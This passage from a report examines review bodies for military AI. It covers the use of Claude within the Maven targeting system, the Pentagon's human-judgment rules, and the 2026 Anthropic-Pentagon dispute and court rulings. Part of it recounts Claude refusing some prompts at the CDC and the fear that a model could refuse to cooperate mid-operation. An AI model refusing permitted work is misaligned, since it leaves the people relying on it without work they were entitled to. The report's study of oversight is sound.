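# Standing review bodies for military AI and for AI developers' deployments

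## What a standing review body is and what it is asked to check

A standing review body is a permanent board, office or court whose job is to check whether an organisation follows its own conduct rules. A conduct rule states in writing what the organisation, its staff or its systems may and may not do. Armed forces have such rules for the use of force, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have them for the use of their models. Militaries now run commercial AI models inside their intelligence and targeting systems, so a reviewer checking whether someone broke a rule may need records from both a military headquarters and a software company.

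A one-off inquiry does a narrower job than a standing review body. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, a cruise missile hit a girls' school in the town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, and the Pentagon opened an investigation. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), investigators preliminarily found that the school building had once belonged to the military base next door and that a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change. Such an inquiry can explain one strike, but it normally has no mandate to search the target database for other buildings whose use has changed, or to return a year later and check whether anyone fixed the process.

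A standing review body checks whether people followed existing rules, while an ethics adviser, which can also be permanent, advises on what to allow. France's Ministry of Armed Forces, for example, has had a Defence Ethics Committee since January 2020. *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) says the committee addresses ethical issues raised by new defence technologies and informs the minister about them.

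A criminal court decides whether a particular person is guilty, and it needs proof of that person's state of mind. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm would be "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage (quoted in the journal *JUSTICE*). Commanders can also be held responsible for their subordinates' crimes under the doctrine of command responsibility. A review body needs to prove much less. If a targeting team skipped its own verification procedure every day for a month, a review body with the right records could report the failure even if no one had committed a provable crime. Some courts, such as the US court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance, do act as standing review bodies, but they supervise an agency rather than try a defendant.

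### Three tasks

Review bodies do up to three things: they approve a system before use, monitor it during use, and investigate after an incident. These tasks call for different evidence. Before use, a body can examine contracts, legal opinions and test results, but it has no record of how the system performs in the field. Persi Paoli and Afina of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research suggest that a board of ethicists, lawyers and experienced officers examine a military AI project while it is still a concept. The board's comments could shape what the military buys and how it tests the product. Rejecting a project at that stage loses little, but the board has to judge it from a plan.

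Monitoring depends on records kept during the work. Pilots and cyber operators already keep detailed logs. Persi Paoli and Afina want AI systems to generate audit trails in the same way, and operations rooms to record every order that concerns an AI system. Investigators later rely on the same records, and without them would have only the wreckage and people's memories to work from.

Approvals also become outdated as developers update models and users find new purposes for them. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, a paper on systems that help humans make targeting decisions, argues for legal checks throughout a system's life, in addition to the weapons review, in which a state checks whether it can lawfully use a new weapon. An organisation can truthfully say it has a review board even if the board only reviews proposals, so it matters which of the three tasks a body performs.

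### The rules of armed conflict and the rules of AI developers

Armed forces at war must obey the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law (IHL). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017), names three basic rules on the conduct of attacks. Distinction requires a force to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack on a legitimate target when the civilian harm the attacker should expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires a force to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military one. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, find that state practice has made proportionality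 customary law in both international and civil wars, so the rule reaches beyond the treaty that codifies it.

Distinction depends largely on facts about the target, though those facts can change. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian train, which may become a military objective once it carries weapons and combatants. Proportionality depends instead on an estimate that somebody made before the attack, and the rule does not define "excessive" with a number. The reviewer therefore has to find out what the commander expected at the time, because the number of people killed, whether zero or many, does not show whether the strike complied with the rule.

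AI developers write most of their own conduct rules. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a developer's models, and a safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer will test for and which safeguards it will have in place before going further. A company can rewrite either document. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) note in *Code, Command, and Conflict* that Google, Meta and OpenAI have lifted their original bans on military use of their models. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, argues that companies are using these policies to set limits that clear public institutions ought to set, and she doubts that contract terms can set those limits effectively.

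### How the two sets of rules came to cover one system

Mishra and colleagues trace the overlap to a change in the technology. Earlier military AI systems each did one thing, such as spotting vehicles in drone video. The language models behind commercial chatbots are general-purpose, so a company that built one for office work can sell it to an army after some adaptation. The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled targeting and intelligence platform, whose lead contractor is the data-integration company Palantir. Palantir brought Claude, the model made by the AI developer Anthropic, onto classified networks through a partnership that dates to November 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS.

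Other developers have followed. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives their purpose as "lawful operational use". Anthropic was not among the eight, after a dispute with the Pentagon over Anthropic's usage limits. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that some of the companies already had contracts while others were still finalising details, and that the Pentagon gave no date for when the models would be available.

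A classified network is a separate computer network for secret information. The Department of Defense's *DISN Connection Process Guide* lists distinct data services for unclassified, Secret and Top Secret material. The May agreements cover what the Pentagon calls Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 handles information up to Secret. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, a cloud provider at this level must provide dedicated machines in approved facilities, physical separation from non-government customers, and a closed environment connected only to SIPRNet, the military's Secret network. Breaking Defense calls Level 7 a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

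Classification alone does not shut the developer out, because a company with cleared staff can operate a classified cloud itself. Palmer (2025), a Google vice-president, says in *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance* that Google's isolated platform can run in data centres that Google manages. An air gap is stricter. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* defines it as physical separation from every other computer or network, so that data moves only when a person carries it across on a removable device. In an air-gapped deployment, a model runs on the customer's network with no connection to its developer. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* says that staff download the software on a machine with internet access, carry it to the isolated site on a portable drive and upload it there. Palmer also describes a portable version that can stay disconnected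 indefinitely. The developer receives no record of what users ask such a model to do unless the customer chooses to provide one.

One deployment can therefore fall under the law of armed conflict, the military's own orders, and a developer's usage policy. Officers answer to commanders and, through them, to political leaders, while the developer's engineers answer to executives and a board. Often a contractor such as Palantir works between the military and the developer, with obligations to both.

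### A model that ranks targets

Suppose a developer licenses a language model to a defence contractor, which builds it into a targeting system on a network classified Secret. During a campaign, an analyst asks the system to rank the enemy's missile batteries by importance. The model analyses sensor detections and intelligence reports and returns a list of forty sites. Officers go through the list, a commander approves some of the sites, and aircraft strike them.

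The case is hypothetical, but it resembles published accounts of the war in Iran. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can use Maven together with Claude to generate target lists by category and rank them by strategic importance. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds of targets with precise coordinates. But according to Defense One, Claude does not itself recommend targets and mostly helps to coordinate Maven's other components. These accounts may be compatible, since Maven contains many models besides Claude. A reviewer would need the system's logs to establish which component produced a particular ranking.

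A reviewer could look at seven points in the hypothetical case. The military steps follow the targeting process as Defense One lays it out.

1. The contract. Does the usage policy allow the model to rank targets, and does anyone have a right to audit?
2. Testing and legal review. How often did the model rank a protected site highly in trials, and did the lawyers consider the ranking software as well as the weapons?
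3. Installation. Which version of the model did the contractor install, and which of the developer's safeguards did it keep?
4. The data. An intelligence directorate builds the database of possible targets and the "no strike" list of places such as schools. A reviewer could sample the entries and see when somebody last checked each one.
5. The query and the ranking. A log would show what the analyst asked, what came back, and which sources the model drew on.
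6. The human decisions. A specialist matches targets to munitions, a lawyer advises the commander, and the commander chooses. A reviewer could measure the time spent on each target and count how often officers rejected one.
7. The aftermath. A reviewer could compare the damage with what the commander expected. Klare notes that the system can turn damage reports into new target lists within minutes, so an error that nobody catches may carry over into the next list.

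The human decisions are the hardest of these to judge from outside. Defense One notes that Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target. According to CSIS, more than 1,000 targets were struck with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war, or roughly one every minute and a half. Outsiders cannot infer from that rate how long anyone looked at a given target, because many people work in parallel and planners may have prepared much of the list before the war. The time available for each target also depends on the size of the staff. CSIS cites an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Critics whom Klare quotes fear that approval will become a formality as officers come to trust the machine, a tendency known as automation bias. A reviewer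 could test that fear with records of how long officers spent on each target and how often they rejected one.

No single reviewer can check all seven points. A reviewer at the developer can read the contract and the company's own tests, but may see nothing more once the model is delivered to an air-gapped network. A military reviewer can examine the database and the logs and interview the officers, but may have no right to find out how the developer trained the model or what the developer learned from testing it.

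### Five properties for comparing review bodies

A review body needs a checkable rule, one that two careful reviewers with the same records would apply in the same way. A good example, from Persi Paoli and Afina, is that a human operator must confirm every target before lethal force is used. But an officer who clicks "confirm" without looking has still complied. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a proposal for a review body inside an AI company, tries to prevent this by ruling out systems so fast or complex that nobody can genuinely evaluate each engagement. That rule is closer to what people care about, but reviewers are more likely to disagree about how to apply it.

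Access means the records, systems and witnesses that the body can reach. It is strongest where the law makes it compulsory, so that the body can obtain records and testimony without the consent of those under review. For military AI, a reviewer also needs a security clearance and a way to examine air-gapped systems, which are isolated from outside networks.

Reviewers' independence depends on who appoints, pays, promotes and can dismiss them. More independent reviewers often have less access. An officer on the targeting staff sees everything but depends on the commander for the next posting, while an outside professor has no career at stake but also no clearance.

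The consequence of a finding depends on the body. Some bodies can stop a deployment, while others can only publish or advise. If leaders are allowed to proceed despite a finding of non-compliance, a decision to do so is an override. An override does leaders more harm if other people learn of it. Under the proposed company framework, management can override its reviewers, but the number of overrides is reported to AI staff every year.

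Permanence is the body's ability to outlast a change of leadership or an embarrassing finding. A legislature has to act to repeal a statute, but a minister or chief executive can often withdraw an internal policy alone. The same applies to the rules themselves. Rosen points out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is internal policy, not statute. Under the company framework, management could still change the body's mandate or abolish it, but would first have to give AI staff 30 days' notice and tell them about any outstanding findings.

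## The written rules, and the 2026 dispute over who sets them

A rule is checkable when it specifies an observable act, a person responsible, and a threshold that separates compliance from breach. In the rule "The duty lawyer signs every strike file before the commander approves it", the act is signing, the duty lawyer is responsible, and the threshold is the moment of the commander's approval. Two reviewers with the same log would count the same number of breaches. If the rule were "Lawyers give every strike due attention", the reviewers could disagree about every file.

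### How checkable the Pentagon's rules are

DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. The reviews are meant to ensure that the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in a Bloomberg News report that NDTV republished in June 2026.

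The directive identifies the responsible people, at least by role. Judgment is harder to verify, because a reviewer can only infer it from traces such as how long an officer kept a file open. The word "appropriate" also sets no threshold for how much judgment is enough. A reviewer can therefore check whether the required review of a weapon took place and who signed it, but cannot count the strikes on a given night in which officers exercised too little judgment.

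One reason to write the rule this way is that no single number would suit every weapon. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has to fire within seconds, while a drone that circles for hours looking for vehicles leaves time for a person to examine each one. But someone then has to set a number for each weapon, or reviewers have nothing to check. Campaigners want the stronger standard of "meaningful human control", but "meaningful" is no easier to measure than "appropriate". The directive's reach is also uncertain because, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

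In 2020 the Pentagon also adopted five ethical principles for AI, under which its systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. These are too general to work as rules, but a reviewer could partly rely on them. Traceability implies records, so a reviewer can check whether a log exists for a particular ranking. Governability implies that people can switch off a system that misbehaves, and a tester can try to do so. "Equitable" is much harder to apply until somebody decides which error rates to compare and how large a difference is acceptable.

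The newest of these texts is the joint targeting doctrine, the US military's official procedure for deciding what to fire at. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it. According to the Bloomberg report in NDTV, the doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. A new chapter describes possible future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems".

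The doctrine is fairly clear about responsibility. Commanders answer for "priorities, effects, and timing" in their area and for adherence to the law of war, whatever automated tool their staff use. Its guidance on AI is much looser. Forces must "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output", but none of the passages that Bloomberg quotes defines over-reliance. A commander could define it, for instance by ordering an audit whenever officers accept more than a set share of the system's recommendations. The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them. Although the document is unclassified, the only edition open to the public dates from 2018, so most people who might want to apply the current doctrine cannot read it.

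### Five reviewers and a twelve-hour shift

Suppose a targeting system produces 1,200 recommendations during a 12-hour shift and five officers review them. The officers have 60 hours between them, or three minutes for each recommendation. If the system produces 7,200 recommendations, they have 30 seconds for each. Both figures assume that nobody takes a break and that only one officer reviews each recommendation.

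| Recommendations in the shift | Recommendations per officer | Seconds each, one officer per target | Seconds each, two officers per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 240 | 180 | 90 |
| 7,200 | 1,440 | 30 | 15 |

Neither shift violates the requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" on the wording alone, because the directive sets no minimum time. The directive also governs the design of a weapon system, and the same design allowed three minutes per target on the quieter shift. The drop to 30 seconds came from a decision about workload and staffing, which a commander may have made long after the design passed review. It is also unclear whether the directive covers software that only recommends targets to people. A reviewer who considers 30 seconds absurd would be stating an opinion, with which the commander could disagree.

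The law of armed conflict is more useful to the reviewer, because its rule of precautions requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target. A 30-second check is hard to defend if the commander could have brought in more officers or struck fewer targets that day, but it may have been all there was time for if enemy crews were about to launch missiles. The reviewer therefore needs to know both how quickly targets were checked and why.

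Averages can mislead too. Officers who spent 30 seconds on each of 1,000 targets and 930 seconds on each of the other 200 would still average 180 seconds. Time is also only a proxy for care. Half a minute may be enough to reconfirm a radar site that a colleague verified an hour ago, but three minutes spent rereading an outdated database entry would not have revealed that a fence separated the school in Minab from the neighbouring base.

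A more checkable rule would specify what the officer has to do in that time. For example:

- Before approving a target, the reviewing officer opens an image of the site less than 30 days old, records its date, and compares the location with the no-strike list.
- If the officer cannot do this, the target goes back to the analysts.
- If the median review time in a shift falls below 90 seconds, the head of the targeting cell reports it to the legal adviser within a day.

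The numbers are invented, and a real staff would have to find its own by testing. Still, two reviewers could apply this rule and get the same answer. The 7,200-target shift would trigger a report, because an average of 30 seconds makes a median of 90 impossible. The uneven version of the 1,200-target shift would also trigger one, since its median is 30 seconds, but the evenly paced version would not. Officers could still cheat by leaving files open while they do something else, and a commander under attack would need an exception. But the rule could require the commander to sign for each exception, so that the reviewer could count them.

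### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Compliance with developers' usage policies is also hard to check. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over the more basic question of whether a developer could hold the military to any limits the developer set.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a lawsuit that Anthropic later brought, describes the terms in detail. Anthropic already applied a looser policy to the military than to its commercial customers. Military users could apply Claude to foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but the policy always prohibited "mass surveillance of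 Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or directly see how the military used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing the Pentagon and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". People on both sides and most of the press also called this "all lawful purposes". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

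Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. On weapons, he said Anthropic believed Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law would be an incomplete safeguard.

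On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by instructing the department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. From then on Anthropic was asking for an exception to a rule that applied to all its competitors.

In mid-February Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* gave the administration's side. A senior official said that the two prohibited categories left a lot of grey area, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier or risk having Claude unexpectedly block one. The complaint about grey areas is fair, because it is unclear how many people an agency must watch before surveillance is "mass", or whether a weapon is autonomous if an officer has ten seconds to cancel the shot. But the Pentagon's own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is at least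 as vague.

The same official complained that an Anthropic executive had asked someone at Palantir whether Claude had played a part in the operation to capture Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro. The official took the question as a sign of disapproval. Anthropic told Axios that it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners beyond routine technical matters. The same exchange seems to have come up in the lawsuit, where the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the record did not show what the executive was concerned about. The court also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before any sanctions, that Anthropic had no objection to the use in question.

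Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

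Two days later Amodei refused in public. He wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never tried to limit its technology on an ad hoc basis. The Pentagon denied wanting to do what Anthropic's limits forbade. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. So both sides publicly rejected roughly the same uses, but they disagreed about whether the contract should prohibit them, and therefore about who would interpret the prohibition in hard cases.

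At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline expired, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He also forbade anyone who does business with the US military from conducting any commercial activity with Anthropic.

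The written justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during military operations. He also cited its insistence on terms stricter than the law, its hostile tone in the press, and its leaders' questions about the use of Claude in an operation. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

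Michael's list should worry anyone who wants a developer to review how customers use its models. A developer's review body would have to ask whether and how a customer used the model in a given operation, and in this case the Pentagon treated such a question as evidence that the supplier was dangerous.

### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged it in two courts. It asked the federal district court in San Francisco to strike down the designation as made under section 3252 of Title 10, a defence procurement statute. It asked the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to strike down the designation as made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

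In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued. Lin (2026) noted that her order did not require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products or stop it from switching to another supplier. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, holding that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic due process and misused Section 3252. That statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access a model after deployment, and undisputed evidence showed that it could not. The court found that the government's remaining claim, that it could not trust Anthropic, rested mainly on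 the company's public criticism.

The D.C. Circuit took a different view from the start, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation during the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military procurement in wartime. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In August, Lin used the same point in Anthropic's favor, reasoning that if every model of this kind is a black box, that is no reason to single out Anthropic.

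On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation 2–1. The wording of the statutes explains much of the difference. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that FASCSA covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority concluded that this requires no malicious intent, and that the way Anthropic had trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the majority did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought FASCSA required malice too.

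The two courts also read the same events differently, so wording does not fully explain their disagreement. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. According to Steptoe, the D.C. Circuit took the refusals as support for the fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate in the middle of an operation and lead to deaths. Lin pointed out that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model rather than the government version, and that Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. Her reading of the incident itself is more persuasive, since refusals by a public chatbot are weak evidence about a model adapted for the military. But the majority did not have to find that a refusal during an operation was likely. It asked whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable, and it gave him the benefit of the doubt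 on national security.

The courts also disagreed about Anthropic's free-speech claim. Lin found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public. The D.C. Circuit held that the government had reacted to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical analysis of the ruling, calls these findings inconsistent. The difference in statutes cannot explain the inconsistency, because both courts applied the First Amendment.

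For now, Lin's permanent injunction bars the government from enforcing the section 3252 designation, while the FASCSA designation still lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance. Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks one is likely here, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of late November there was no sign of a decision.

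The Pentagon has not softened its position either. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, which Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces in part, Michael said that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He said its terms forbid using Claude for battlefield management and weapons development, which would be much broader restrictions than the two limits in the court record. He also said the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities".

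Both courts reviewed the government's response to Anthropic's usage policy. Whether anyone had broken the policy was never at issue, so the litigation has produced detailed evidence about the negotiations but no finding on whether the military kept to the two limits while they applied.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

Anthropic's terms are on the record because it sued. Axios gives only an outline of its competitors' terms in the months before the break. By mid-February, OpenAI, Google and xAI had each agreed to exempt their unclassified work with the Pentagon from the safeguards that apply to ordinary users. The Pentagon wanted all of them to allow use for "all lawful purposes" on both classified and unclassified networks. A senior official claimed that one of the three, which the official did not name, had agreed to this and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic.

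OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer". In a leaked internal message described by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei dismissed this layer as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just gained from Anthropic's loss, so the message is poor evidence of how well OpenAI's safeguards work. OpenAI and Google also joined the May agreements for classified networks. The phrase "lawful operational use" comes from the Pentagon's press release, and the contracts themselves may contain more terms.

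| Where the wording comes from | Wording | What a reviewer would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon | No "mass surveillance of Americans" or "lethal autonomous warfare" | Whether the use amounts to either |
| Hegseth's memo of January 2026 | "Any lawful use" | Whether any law forbids the use |
| Announcement of the May 2026 agreements, including those with OpenAI and Google | "Lawful operational use" | Whether any law forbids the use, and perhaps what "operational" excludes |

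Under an "all lawful purposes" clause, an agency that uses a model for illegal surveillance breaks the contract as well as the law. The clause differs from Anthropic's limit where the law is silent or out of date. Suppose an agency lawfully holds travel records, purchase histories and public social media posts, and asks a model to combine them into a profile of every resident of a city. Anthropic's limit would probably forbid this. Under "all lawful purposes", the reviewer would have to find a law against combining records that the agency was allowed to hold separately.

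The clause also gives the Pentagon's lawyers, in practice, the first say on whether a use is allowed. A supplier can check a use against its own list of prohibitions if it learns of the use, but judging whether a classified operation is lawful requires the facts of the operation and often the government's own legal opinions. A review body at OpenAI or Google could look for breaches of such a clause, but it would rarely have enough information to find one.

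### Who should set the limits

The first argument for leaving the decision to the government is accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a secretary of war, but nobody elects the chief executive of an AI company. The second argument is practical. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the operational uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. If eight suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, an officer would have to remember which model could do which job. Nor could a commander plan an operation around calling a supplier in real time to request an exception, which Anthropic's leaders suggested at one meeting, according to Michael's court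 declaration.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but weaker ones for barring defence contractors from any dealings with Anthropic, even on non-military work, as Hegseth announced in February. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it preferred another supplier. Lin's ruling depends on this distinction, leaving the government free to choose its supplier but limiting what it may do to one it rejects.

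Supporters of supplier limits can point out that Anthropic trains and tests Claude, so it has seen failures that a customer may not have seen. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from this knowledge, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. The argument works well for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic's main objection was that the model was not reliable enough. It works less well for surveillance, because a more accurate model would make mass surveillance easier. On surveillance, Anthropic was partly defending a political value, and an elected government has a stronger claim to decide such questions.

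The dispute also affects other companies. Seventeen former senior national security officials, from Republican and Democratic administrations, asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling. They argued that no developer can promise safe products if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer raises the same concern outside AI, asking whether a logistics firm would become a supply chain risk if it refused to send employees into a war zone without adequate protection.

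But the dispute also showed that a supplier's limits can do little by themselves. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model it had delivered, so its two limits depended on the Pentagon's honesty. A company can also drop its limits when they become expensive, and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks.

The remaining option is legislation, and Rosen's argument that public institutions should set these limits fits the facts of the dispute well. An "all lawful purposes" clause allows only what the law allows, so if Congress prohibited a particular kind of AI surveillance, the prohibition would apply under every supplier's contract that has such a clause. Amodei's complaint about outdated law is also, in effect, a request for new law. And if the Pentagon meant what Parnell said in February, a statute against mass surveillance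 and against weapons without human involvement would not stop it from doing anything it wants to do today.

Legislation might constrain the military later, however. Two months after Parnell's statement, the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine that describes a possible future need for fully autonomous systems, and commanders could reasonably ask Congress not to rule them out. Legislators would also have to define "autonomous weapons", a drafting problem that Anthropic and the Pentagon could not solve. Even so, legislation is the best of these options for settling the matter, because it would bind both the military and its suppliers, and neither a secretary nor a chief executive could withdraw it alone. A court could interpret the law in hard cases, though someone would still have to bring it the facts.

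### The June 2026 memorandum

Meanwhile, President Trump changed the policy without new legislation. In early June 2026 he issued a memorandum on AI in national security, summarised in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). The memorandum replaced the Biden administration's policy, National Security Memorandum 25, and its attached guidance. It directs agencies to adopt AI faster and gives them 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures so that they can quickly bring in advanced models from several suppliers. An agency with several suppliers depends less on any one of them, so each has less leverage to insist on limits.

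The memorandum prohibits agencies from using AI for censorship, ideological bias or "unlawful surveillance". Like the "all lawful purposes" clause, the surveillance ban adds no limit beyond existing law, because it covers only surveillance that is already unlawful. The memorandum also required other government bodies to issue governance policies for AI in national security systems within 90 days. Those policies might be more useful to a reviewer than the prohibitions if they assign specific duties to specific officials.

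Trump also ordered the secretary of war to update the directive on autonomy in weapon systems within 90 days and to review it every year. An annual review could make the rule easier to check, because the Pentagon could use it to replace "appropriate" with figures for particular weapons. The Pentagon could equally use the review to loosen the rule as the technology improves.

The 90 days ran out in early September, and there appears to have been no public report of a new directive since then. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine in April. Until the text appears, an outside reviewer can only work from the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", without knowing whether that is still the rule.

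## How a chain of command differs from corporate governance

Someone with authority has to enforce the limits on military AI, whoever writes them. In the US armed forces, operational orders go from the president through the secretary of war to the combatant commanders, who each run operations in one region or field, and then down to the officers in a targeting cell. Most large American companies are Delaware corporations, whose shareholders own the company but cannot give orders to employees. The shareholders elect directors, who appoint officers such as the chief executive, and the officers direct the staff.

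### Who may refuse

A soldier who refuses an order can be prosecuted under national law, as *The question of superior orders and the responsibility of Commanding Officers* (2010) points out. An employee usually risks no more than dismissal. American courts-martial also presume that an order was lawful, so a soldier who disobeys bears the risk of having misjudged it.

The duty to obey does not extend to plainly criminal orders. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, *Superior orders and prescription of law*, allows a defendant to plead superior orders only if the defendant was legally obliged to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not "manifestly unlawful". Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful. The United States has not joined the International Criminal Court (ICC), but its Manual for Courts-Martial similarly rules out the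 defence if the accused knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known.

An order to shoot prisoners is well past that limit, but few orders about AI will be. Suppose a colonel orders the busier of the two shifts calculated earlier, with 30 seconds for each target. An officer on that shift may think this reckless, but the colonel has not ordered anyone to commit a crime. The officer can ask a legal adviser for help or complain to an inspector general, but has to keep working in the meantime. The right to refuse therefore does little to enforce rules about how carefully people check a machine's output.

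An engineer at an AI developer has more freedom and can decline to work on a military contract or resign over it. But if the company has already delivered the model to an air-gapped network, the model will keep running there whatever the engineer does.

### Responsibility for what subordinates do

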